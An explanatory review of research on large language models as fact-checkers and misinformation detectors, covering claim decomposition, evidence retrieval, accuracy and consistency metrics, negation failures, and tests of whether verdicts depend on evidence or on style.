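# Misinformation Detection with Large Language Models: Logical Inconsistency, Superficial Verification, and the Evidence on Decomposition and Debate

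## How a language model checks a claim, and two ways it fails

Misinformation detection means finding false or misleading statements in news stories, social media posts and other text. Professional fact-checkers at organisations such as PolitiFact can spend hours or days on a single statement. Researchers have worked on automating the job since the 2010s, and many now use large language models. These programs are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language.

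Experts do not fully agree on what misinformation is. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 43% of 150 academics chose the definition "false and misleading information", and another 30% chose the same words with the condition that people spread it unintentionally. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) leaves intent out, on the grounds that intent belongs to the person who shares a statement, not to the statement. False information from someone who knows it is false is called disinformation. The National Academies' definition covers only science, but its description of misinformation as information that "asserts or implies" something against the weight of the evidence is useful in other fields too.

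The word "implies" matters because a sentence can mislead even when everything it states is true. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a man who "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". Most readers assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If he had decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are still true, but those readers come away with a false belief.

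The following claim has a similar flaw. It is invented, and it will come back often:

> A 2021 study of 40 people found that the supplement lowers blood pressure, so the health ministry now recommends it.

In this invented example, the study exists and did find this. The ministry does recommend the supplement, but it has recommended it since 2018, three years before the study came out. The claim gets both facts right, but its "so" is false because the study didn't lead to the recommendation.

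### Labelling a news item and checking a claim

Fake-news detection systems label a whole article or post, while fact-checking systems assess a single claim, meaning a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) notes that fake-news labels sometimes also cover things other than truth, such as whether an article is satire.

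The system in *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to give each whole item a single label, REAL or FAKE. Items average about 100 words in one dataset, made up of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, and about 212 in the other. A reader can't tell from one label which sentence in a 212-word item is false. Some posts also contain nothing to check. The original Weibo data include "It's heartbreaking!", labeled FAKE, and "Repost on Weibo", labeled REAL. Han and colleagues sensibly removed such posts before their main experiments.

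Checking one claim avoids this problem, but the system also has to find evidence and show that it is relevant to the claim.

### The steps

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, divide the work of professional fact-checkers into nine stages, from monitoring public debate to correcting verdicts after publication. Automated systems cover only some of these stages. A full system chooses a claim, splits it into parts, retrieves evidence, compares the parts with the evidence, combines the results and explains the verdict. Many systems are simpler. The basic version in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) has two modules, one that retrieves the most relevant documents and one that predicts a verdict from them.

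The first step is choosing which claims to check, because most sentences are not worth checking and some cannot be checked. Guo and colleagues contrast "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January", whose truth the public would want to know, with "water is wet". Their examples of uncheckable statements are "I woke up at 7 am today", for which nobody can collect suitable evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", which is a matter of taste.

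Splitting, or decomposition, turns one claim into smaller sub-claims that the system can check separately. The supplement claim gives at least four:

- a 2021 study tested the supplement on 40 people;
- the study found that the supplement lowers blood pressure;
- the ministry now recommends the supplement;
- the ministry recommends it because of the study.

A system can easily miss the fourth statement because it corresponds to a single two-letter word, while each of the first three corresponds to an obvious part of the sentence. If the system leaves out the fourth, the remaining three statements are all true.

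Next the system retrieves evidence, from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from the web. One claim may need several passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a system needs to find that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. A search on the words of the claim could easily miss the passage about Alder, because the only content word they share is "France". The supplement claim poses the same difficulty because it does not mention the decisive fact, the year 2018.

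*Show Me the Work* (2025) cites an analysis of papers whose stated aim was to automate fact-checking, which found that only 31% included a method for retrieving evidence, while 81% relied solely on classification (predicting the label).

The verifier is the model that compares a claim with the evidence and gives the verdict. Its core task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Suppose the system finds a ministry web page with the sentence "We have recommended this supplement since 2018." That sentence supports the claim "the ministry recommends the supplement" and contradicts the claim "the ministry first recommended the supplement after 2021", but it leaves open whether the supplement works.

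These relations give the three common verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the quality of the evidence. Some datasets add a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence, including AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking organisations. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses AVeriTeC to compare different ways of using computation to check a claim.

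If the system has split the claim, it must combine the results for the parts. A simple rule is to label the whole claim supported when the evidence supports every part, and refuted when the evidence contradicts any part. For the supplement claim, this rule gives the right answer only if "because of the study" is one of the parts.

The last step is the explanation, though some systems produce it earlier. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes systems that produce the explanation before the verdict, together with it, after it, or in an independent process. The order affects how far a reader can trust the explanation, because a justification written for a finished verdict may be sensible and still have played no part in the decision.

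Kekatos and colleagues argue that the output of these systems generally doesn't show which document determined the verdict, what would have changed the verdict, or whether the same claim in different words would have received the same one. Without this information, readers can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer.

### Logical inconsistency and superficial verification

Han and colleagues' abstract lists "logical inconsistency and superficial verification" as obstacles to using language models for misinformation detection, and they propose a debate between several model instances as a remedy. They do not define either term. The closest they come to a definition is the remark that models often "take the text at face value". Their experiments count correct labels without measuring either failure on its own. Their diagnosis is plausible, but the definitions and the evidence for it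 have to come from other work.

**Logical inconsistency** means giving verdicts on related claims that cannot all be right. The simplest case is accepting both a claim and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an example from experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, in which LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as notorious for changing their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

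Models newer than LLaMa-2 still have this problem. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, given no worked examples, was only 50% consistent on nested negation, where one "not" sits inside another. It did much better on other kinds of statement, such as those in basic propositional logic (86%).

Researchers also use "logical inconsistency" for a different fault. In *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, it mostly means that a model has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them. One model correctly noted that Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, but then gave the total as 8 years. Readers can find this kind of error within a single answer, without a second claim to compare.

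Pavlíček and colleagues found a stranger example of this while studying where errors arise. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The verifier had the right passage and concluded in its written reasoning that the passage refuted the claim, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found that no passage backed this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

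**Superficial verification** means reaching a verdict from wording, plausibility or memory rather than from the evidence. Some early systems used only the text of the claim. Guo and colleagues note that a system that relies on surface patterns will miss misinformation that is well presented.

A language model can also take a shortcut by judging a claim from memory, which often gives the right answer. This memory, called parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and can use without being shown a source. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, using the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". A small model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, judged the claim supported and cited the sentence that supports it. When the researchers removed that sentence and asked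 again, the model should have answered that it lacked evidence. Instead, it gave the same verdict and cited a different sentence that did not establish the claim.

Relying on memory is a failure even when the verdict is correct, as it is about Queen forming in London, though perhaps not for a user who only wants to know about Queen. Memory goes out of date, and the user can't tell from the verdict when it has. *CANDY* gives "The current president is Joe Biden" as an example of the stale facts that models rely on. If the health ministry withdrew its recommendation last month, a verifier working from memory would still support the claim that the recommendation exists, even if it were given the withdrawal notice. The citation is also misleading, because it implies that a document settled the matter when it did not.

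The size of the problem depends on the model and the test. In their comparison of roles and model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Their systems still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims and abstained on the rest. The researchers do not count every such decision as an error, because a model may have learned the answer in training.

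More checking does not always help either. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, tend to over-verify. They perform more checks than ordinary models and tend to call an item fake if any one check indicates that it is, which biases them towards "fake".

A verifier can fail in either way and still give the right verdict. The right verdict on the supplement claim is "refuted", because the ministry's recommendation came before the study. A verifier that refutes the claim because stories about supplements are usually hype, or because 40 people is a small sample, gives the right verdict but has checked the claim only superficially. It would probably also refute a true version of the claim, in which the ministry had acted on the study.

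A different verifier might support the claim and refute its negation. Those two verdicts fit together perfectly, and both are wrong.

A verifier can accept the study, its finding and the recommendation, yet refute the whole sentence without contradicting itself, because the whole sentence contains more than those three parts. Someone testing consistency could mistake this for a contradiction. The verifier would contradict itself if it accepted the whole sentence but denied that the ministry recommends the supplement.

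### Counting right verdicts

Most studies report how often a system's labels match those of human annotators. The usual measures all come from a table of counts. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, of which 20 are false and 80 are true, and that its job is to catch the false ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Verdict: refuted | Verdict: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 12 | 8 | 20 |
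| Claim is true | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right: (12 + 76) / 100, or 88%. *Precision* is the share of "refuted" verdicts that are right: 12 / 16, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of false claims that the verifier catches: 12 / 20, or 60%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

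$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a model's accuracy on each class. The verifier is right on 60% of the false claims and 95% of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, about ten points below its plain accuracy.

The difference between accuracy and balanced accuracy matters when one class is much larger than the other. A program that answered "supported" to every one of these claims would score 80% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its recall on false claims would be zero. In an earlier experiment that Pavlíček and colleagues describe, a 9-billion-parameter model gave fewer correct verdicts than a constant answer would have. Their study of where errors arise reports 65.0% accuracy and 57.6% balanced accuracy for one setup on AVeriTeC. The choice of measure makes little difference in *Debate-to-Detect*,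 because its two datasets contain nearly equal numbers of real and fake items.

All five measures use only the final labels, so the verifier that refuted the supplement claim because 40 people is a small sample scores the same as one that found the 2018 recommendation and compared the dates.

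## Testing whether verdicts are logically consistent

A test for logical inconsistency compares at least two verdicts. The tester takes a claim, writes a second claim that has a known logical relation to it, asks the model about each, and checks whether the verdicts are consistent with that relation.

Researchers test logical consistency in many ways. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Some studies test whether a model gives opposite answers to opposite statements, and others test whether it gives the same answer to two statements with the same meaning. Others test whether a model that puts A before B and B before C also puts A before C.

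Ghosh and colleagues built the most detailed test of logical consistency for fact-checking. Most of the models they tested are small and now old, but their definitions are clear, and their published tables are full enough to show what a consistency score measures.

### Three conditions

Write $V(q) = 1$ if the model accepts a fact $q$ and $V(q) = 0$ if it rejects it. The signs $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "not", "and" and "or". Ghosh and colleagues call a model consistent if

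$$V(\neg q) = \neg V(q)$$
$$V(p \wedge q) = V(p) \wedge V(q)$$
$$V(p \vee q) = V(p) \vee V(q)$$

To be logically consistent, the model must accept exactly one of a fact and its negation. It must accept "p and q" exactly when it accepts both parts, and "p or q" exactly when it accepts at least one. Any statement in propositional logic can be built from "not", "and" and "or", so longer statements need no extra conditions.

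Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, broke the condition for "and" in one of the paper's examples. It rejected the fact that Brazil plays artistic gymnastics but accepted that artistic gymnastics was a sport at the 2012 Summer Olympics. When the researchers joined the two facts with "and", it accepted the combined statement.

None of the conditions mentions truth. A model could be wrong about every simple fact and still satisfy all three.

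A model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies the conditions for "and" and "or", since it accepts p, q, "p and q" and "p or q". It fails only the condition for negation, because it accepts both a fact and its opposite.

Ghosh and colleagues tested Llama2-13B on one of De Morgan's laws, which states that "not (p or q)" means the same as "not p and not q". Before any extra training, the model called both sides true regardless of the facts, so its consistency was 1.00 but its accuracy was 0.25.

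### Swapping the object

The facts come from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Thomas Mann | award winner | Nobel Prize in Literature". Ghosh and colleagues built three datasets:

- FreebaseLFC, from a version of the Freebase graph with about 592,000 facts;
- NELLLFC, from NELL, a graph of about 143,000 facts that a program collected by reading the web;
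- WikiLFC, from a Wikidata graph with about 601 million facts, which they used only for simple facts.

For each question, a program searches the graph outwards from the subject and adds roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of related facts to the prompt. The model then answers yes or no. It can usually find the answer in the prompt, so it doesn't have to know it already. Without the added facts, Llama2-7B had an accuracy of 0.51 and a consistency of 0.03 on simple Freebase facts, meaning it gave the same answer to a fact and its negation 97% of the time. With them, accuracy rose to 0.88 and consistency to 0.77.

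The researchers negate a fact by replacing its object with one that makes the statement false. For example, "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" becomes "The capital of Vietnam is Sorkh Qaleh", a place in Iran. They argue that the notion of consistency doesn't depend on how the fact is negated.

That is hard to accept, because the Sorkh Qaleh sentence is false but isn't the negation of the Hanoi sentence. A model that rejected both would be wrong about Hanoi without contradicting itself, since it might believe the capital is a third city. Some relations also allow several right answers. One of the paper's examples of inconsistency is a model that accepted two different films as winners of the Golden Globe for best director. The model was wrong about one of them, but it didn't contradict itself, because the award goes to a new film nearly every year.

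Swapping a term in the supplement claim also fails to negate it. A swap might turn "the health ministry recommends the supplement" into "the health ministry recommends fish oil", but a ministry can recommend both. The negation is "the health ministry does not recommend the supplement". Language models often handle the word "not" badly, and a swap doesn't test this.

The swap tests whether a model can tell the right object from a wrong one when given the relevant facts. A fact-checker needs that skill because many false claims are true claims with one name changed. But the skill is closer to accuracy than to logical consistency, and the published numbers support this.

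### Consistency calculated from accuracy

Suppose a model judges a set of pairs, each with one true statement and one false one. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which the model gets both right, $o$ the share in which it gets exactly one right, and $w$ the share in which it gets both wrong. These shares add up to 1.

Accuracy $A$ counts single verdicts, so a pair with one right answer counts half:

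$$A = b + \tfrac{1}{2}o$$

Consistency $C$ is the share of pairs with opposite verdicts. The verdicts are opposite when both are right and also when both are wrong:

$$C = b + w$$

Replacing $o$ with $1 - b - w$ in the equation for accuracy gives $b = 2A - 1 + w$, and therefore

$$C = 2A - 1 + 2w$$

If a model almost never gets both members of a pair wrong, $w$ is close to zero, and the consistency follows from the accuracy. The table compares this prediction with the reported scores, all from models without extra training or special instructions.

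| Model and data | Accuracy | $2A - 1$ | Reported consistency | Implied share with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, NELL | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Llama2-13B, Wiki | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Llama2-7B, NELL | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, Freebase | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 | about 0.05 |
| Gemma-2B, FEVER | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.95 | about 0.25 |

In the paper's main results for simple facts, the reported consistency is within 0.02 of $2A - 1$, where $A$ is accuracy, both before and after training. For these facts, the consistency score therefore provides almost no information beyond accuracy.

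The last row of the table differs because it comes from a different test. FEVER is a collection of claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and Ghosh and colleagues wrote real negations of them by hand. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was highly consistent in judging each claim and its negation, but it got both answers wrong about a quarter of the time.

Gemma-2B may have achieved its high consistency by reacting to the word "not", which would be superficial verification. Ghosh and colleagues used 580 supported claims and 220 refuted ones. A model that accepted every original claim and rejected every sentence with an added "not" would be right twice on each supported claim and wrong twice on each refuted one, for an accuracy of 0.725 and a consistency of 1.00. Gemma-2B's scores were close to that, at 0.73 and 0.95. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers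 don't break the answers down.

The formula doesn't apply to compound facts, where consistency measures something separate from accuracy. On NELL facts joined by "and", Gemma-2B had an accuracy of 0.33 and a consistency of 0.78. In at least 45% of cases, its verdicts were therefore consistent with each other but its verdict on the compound fact was wrong.

Some of this consistency probably comes from answering "yes" too often. Llama2-7B scored 0.26 on NELL facts joined by "and" and 0.75 on those joined by "or". If the four combinations of true and false parts are equally common, a model that accepts every compound fact would score 0.25 on "and" facts and 0.75 on "or" facts.

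### Training and instructions

Ghosh and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They used 1,000 examples each of plain facts, swapped facts, facts joined by "and" and facts joined by "or", all from Freebase. They trained for correct answers rather than for consistency, reasoning that a model that is right about a compound fact and all of its parts can't be inconsistent about them.

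| Model and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Freebase, "and" | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B, NELL, "and" | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama2-7B, NELL, "or" | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Average of the main results | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The gains carried over to NELL and, for some models, to Wiki, although the training used neither. But in the "or" row, accuracy hardly changed and consistency fell by 17 points. One likely reason is that training reduced the model's tendency to answer "yes", which had been enough to keep its answers consistent. Longer training also lowered scores on two general tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, so the researchers advise stopping after a few rounds.

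The researchers also tried a simpler option, instructing the model to answer "yes" when the fact is in the list and "no" otherwise. This slightly reduced Llama2-13B's consistency, from 0.81 to 0.79 on Freebase, from 0.76 to 0.72 on NELL and from 0.92 to 0.90 on Wiki.

In the paper's appendices, instructions made larger models more consistent on simple Freebase facts, raising Llama2-70B's consistency from 0.53 to 0.99 and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.98. The main text's case for fine-tuning over prompting therefore applies mostly to small models. With a current model, it makes sense to try a clear instruction before fine-tuning.

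Instructions may not be enough to make verdicts consistent on more complicated statements. The researchers tested GPT-4o on these, but only without instructions. Its consistency was 0.81 on statements of the form "p and (q or r)" and 0.64 on a set of 100 two-step arguments. In one of these arguments, "Oceania contains New Zealand and New Zealand contains Auckland" should get the same verdict as "Oceania contains Auckland".

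It's also possible to train on the rules themselves. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, penalise a model in proportion to how far its beliefs break a rule. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower" and $p_2$ the probability it gives to "a daffodil is mortal". The only way to break the rule is to accept the flower and deny the mortality, so the penalty is

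$$L = -\log\left(1 - p_1(1 - p_2)\right)$$

With invented values of $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, the penalty is about 0.45. Training could lower it by raising $p_2$, as intended, or by lowering $p_1$. Lowering $p_1$ to 0.1 cuts the penalty to about 0.04, but the model then assigns a low probability to daffodils being flowers. Calanzone and colleagues address this by adding known facts to the rules.

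The model was small by current standards, with 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.99 and its F1 score from 0.81 to 0.96. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of known facts gave a consistency of 0.72 and an F1 score of 0.03, because the model learned to call almost everything false. An earlier system, which left the model unchanged and passed its answers to a separate logic solver, reached 0.91 on both measures.

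### Why models contradict themselves

Models give inconsistent verdicts partly because they usually answer each question from scratch. Ghosh and colleagues test each fact in its own prompt, and the second prompt doesn't include the model's answer to the first. The two verdicts are consistent only if the same training and evidence happen to produce compatible answers.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measured inconsistency in models' answers to questions about order in time. They took sets of 20 items and asked models which item in each pair came first. Consistent answers put the items in a single order, while inconsistent answers create loops, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The inconsistency score is roughly the share of answers that one would have to reverse to remove every loop. On a set called "Art", GPT-4o scored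 4.2%, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 14.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 63.7%.

Giving a model a record of its earlier answers doesn't completely prevent contradictions. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes long series of questions about physical properties such as density and hardness, where each answer limits which later answers are consistent. GPT-4o answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 trials. GPT-4o-mini never did, and most often failed after 20 to 30 questions. Contradictions seem to build up as the model gives more answers, even when it can still read the earlier ones.

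Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, though some changes have far more effect than others. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* uses 350 questions, each with four rewritten versions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of them. The second figure mixes consistency with accuracy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would count as inconsistent.

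If every version were as easy as the original and errors were independent, the model would get all five right about 94.6% of the time ($0.989^5$). It did so far less often, so the rewritten versions must have been harder.

This model made far more errors when the logic of a sentence was rearranged than when its grammar was. It got 98.7% of pairs fully correct when a sentence was put into the passive voice, but 72.4% when a rule was replaced with its contrapositive, such as changing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

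Reasoning before answering helps some models. o4-mini got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions, and a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. The same setting left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%, because losses on one kind of question cancelled gains on others. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and all 119 of those answers were wrong. A fact-checker that made the same error would return "not enough evidence" for claims that the evidence settles.

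Negation is a separate weakness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it is asked a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same question with "not" added. A model that answered "Madrid" to the first question should name something else for the second. Across eight models, the average rate of repeating the original answer ranged from 37% to 71%. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

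To find out why, the researchers traced the computation in several open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3-12B. People seem to process "not Madrid" by first thinking of Madrid and then ruling it out. In the models, "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a default alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". Sometimes the retrieval of "Madrid" isn't weakened enough. When Gemma handled "not" correctly, the share of one component's attention that went to words like "Spain", which point to the answer, fell from its normal 36% to 9%. When Gemma failed, the share fell only from 38% to 17%.

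Models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues therefore designed a training method that requires a larger shift away from more confident answers. The method raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on the kind of question used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on five other sets, with little loss of general ability.

These failure rates don't measure how often verdicts are wrong. Few people ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. Yes-or-no questions are also easier. In the reformulation test, GPT-5.4 correctly answered both the original question and a version with one added "not" 98.6% of the time. A single "not" in a claim is probably a small problem for a recent verifier, but several together are still risky.

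### Contradictions inside one prompt

A verifier may also encounter contradictions in the retrieved evidence. Suppose one page shows that the ministry recommends the supplement and another shows that it has withdrawn the recommendation. The verifier must recognize that the pages conflict, but it doesn't have to remember anything because both are in the prompt.

One test suggests that models small enough to run on a single graphics card often miss contradictions in a prompt. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen models with downloadable weights a chain of rules such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2". The prompt also stated that X0 is true and X2 is false, a contradiction that a model can find only by applying the first two rules. The models had to say whether the last item in the chain was true, false or indeterminate, and the researchers counted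 "indeterminate" as correct.

The seven models without special training in reasoning scored between 0 and 0.003. They mostly followed the chain to its end and answered "true". The nine reasoning models scored between 0.075 and 0.725. Most of the models could follow a chain of 128 steps almost perfectly when nothing contradicted it, so length was not the difficulty.

The scores near zero probably exaggerate the weakness. The prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this. A fact-checking system can avoid the ambiguity by including a verdict for conflicting evidence, as AVeriTeC does, and telling the verifier when to use it.

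The position of the contradiction also affected some models. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama scored 0.90 when the contradiction came last and 0.55 when it came first, while a larger version did better with the contradiction first. Each position had only 20 trials, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

### Consistency as a sign of confidence

A model's verdict may deserve more trust if the model still gives the same verdict when someone pushes it towards the opposite one. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide whether a system needs to search for evidence.

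They ask the model for $K$ explanations on the assumption that a claim $c$ is true, and $K$ more on the assumption that it is false. A separate natural language inference model then estimates the probability $\phi$ that one explanation contradicts another. The consistency score is 1 minus the average over all pairs, taken in both directions:

$$\gamma(c) = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\phi(r_i^+, r_j^-) + \phi(r_j^-, r_i^+)}{2}$$

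Here $r_i^+$ is an explanation that assumes the claim is true and $r_j^-$ is one that assumes it is false. If the claim is that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that has learned the correct answer will name Canberra under both assumptions, so its explanations agree and the score is close to 1. A model that hasn't learned it may generate explanations that support whichever assumption it is given, which gives a low score.

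Vague explanations can also score well, because two texts that commit to nothing don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second score for certainty. In most cases this is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and to "false", so probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 would give 0.65. The two scores together decide what the system does next:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
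|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Answer from memory, without a search | Search for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| **Low certainty** | Ask the model what information is missing, then search for it | Search in several rounds |

The researchers compared this system with four others, including FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search. On HoVer, a set of claims that need several pieces of evidence, the new system with GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims, against 0.66 for FIRE. On the scientific claims in SciFact, the scores were 0.62 and 0.58. The samples had only 190 and 187 claims, so the four-point gap on SciFact could easily be due to chance.

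They also measured how closely each kind of confidence matches accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of verdicts and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and lower is better. With GPT-4o-mini on HoVer, the error was 0.39 for the model's stated confidence and 0.21 for the combined score. The combined score beat stated confidence in all 15 pairings of five models with three datasets.

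The consistency score alone did better than the combined score in nine of the 15 settings, although Wang and colleagues describe the combined score as best in nearly all settings. With GPT-4o-mini on HoVer, its error was 0.17. Comparing explanations under opposite assumptions seems useful, but adding certainty often makes the estimate worse.

Neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently and consistently. If the health ministry withdrew its recommendation after the model's training ended, the model would still score high on both certainty and consistency, so the system would never search for the withdrawal notice.

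## Testing whether the verdict depends on the evidence

A verifier can pass every consistency test without using any evidence if its memory gives compatible answers. To find out whether a verdict depends on the evidence, a tester has to change the input and see whether the verdict responds as it should.

| Possible basis for the verdict | Change to the input | Verdict expected from a verifier that uses the evidence |
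|---|---|---|
| Style and tone | Rewrite the text in another style but keep the facts | Same as before |
| How plausible the claim sounds | Withhold all the evidence | Not enough evidence |
| Words that the claim and evidence share | Supply passages on the right subject that don't settle the claim | Not enough evidence |
| A remembered fact or published fact-check | Remove the decisive evidence, or alter it to reverse the answer | Not enough evidence, or the reversed verdict |
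| Lack of support, mistaken for refutation | Remove the decisive evidence | Not enough evidence, rather than refuted |

For the supplement claim, the decisive evidence is the ministry's web page, which shows that the recommendation dates from 2018. If the tester removes that page or changes "2018" to "2022", the verifier should stop refuting the claim. The date change shouldn't switch the verdict to "supported", though, because a recommendation made after the study may still have had nothing to do with the study. If the verifier answers "refuted" every time, it didn't base its verdict on the page.

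### Judging by wording and style

The simplest test is to give a system only the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, recount that Schuster and colleagues did this with FEVER in 2019 and found that classifiers that saw only the claims were competitive with systems that also saw the evidence. The habits of the people who wrote FEVER's claims can leave patterns in the wording that hint at the verdict. If false claims contain "not" more often than true ones, for example, a classifier can learn to label any claim containing "not" as refuted. A high score on FEVER therefore doesn't show that a system used the evidence.

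A language model that hasn't trained on a dataset's labels can't learn such habits from them, but it can still answer without evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) gave Llama 3.1 claims without any evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and reached a verdict on the rest.

They also had the model write supporting, refuting or neutral documents, which a fact-checking system then used to search for real evidence. About half of the evidence it retrieved was unique to each slant, yet the final verdicts were stable. The different passages may all have supported the same verdict, or they may have had little influence on it. To distinguish these explanations, a tester needs to know which verdict each set of evidence should produce.

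The first work on style tested detectors trained to label whole articles. Wu and colleagues rewrote fake articles in the style of reputable outlets but kept the false claims. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) reports that this lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to about 38%.

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher test, in which a feature such as sentiment is correlated with the label in the training set and the correlation is reversed in the test set. For example, most fake items might be negative in training and positive in the test. BERT, a small language model from 2018, averaged 78.1% accuracy under normal conditions but 9.1% when sentiment was the misleading feature, because it had mostly learned to detect sentiment.

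In the same test, the accuracy of two prompted language models fell only slightly, from 53.9% to 51.9% for Mistral and from 58.8% to 52.6% for Llama 3. This is weak evidence of robustness, because neither model had been trained on the misleading pairs and neither did much better than guessing to begin with.

Prompted models can still fail badly when the style changes. Singh and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on news rewritten so that fake articles imitated CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones imitated tabloids such as *The Sun*. On one dataset, the most damaging rewrite cut LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 86.9% to 37.1%, well below chance, while its confidence on rewritten articles stayed near 95%. In a separate comparison, nearly all the damage came from sensational and emotional rewrites rather than neutral ones. The researchers couldn't rule out that sensational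 text makes these models worse at every task, including ones unrelated to truth.

Style seems to explain less in larger and newer models. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to label real articles without giving them any evidence. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard news stories fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% and 7.4% fake, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear gap between the two categories.

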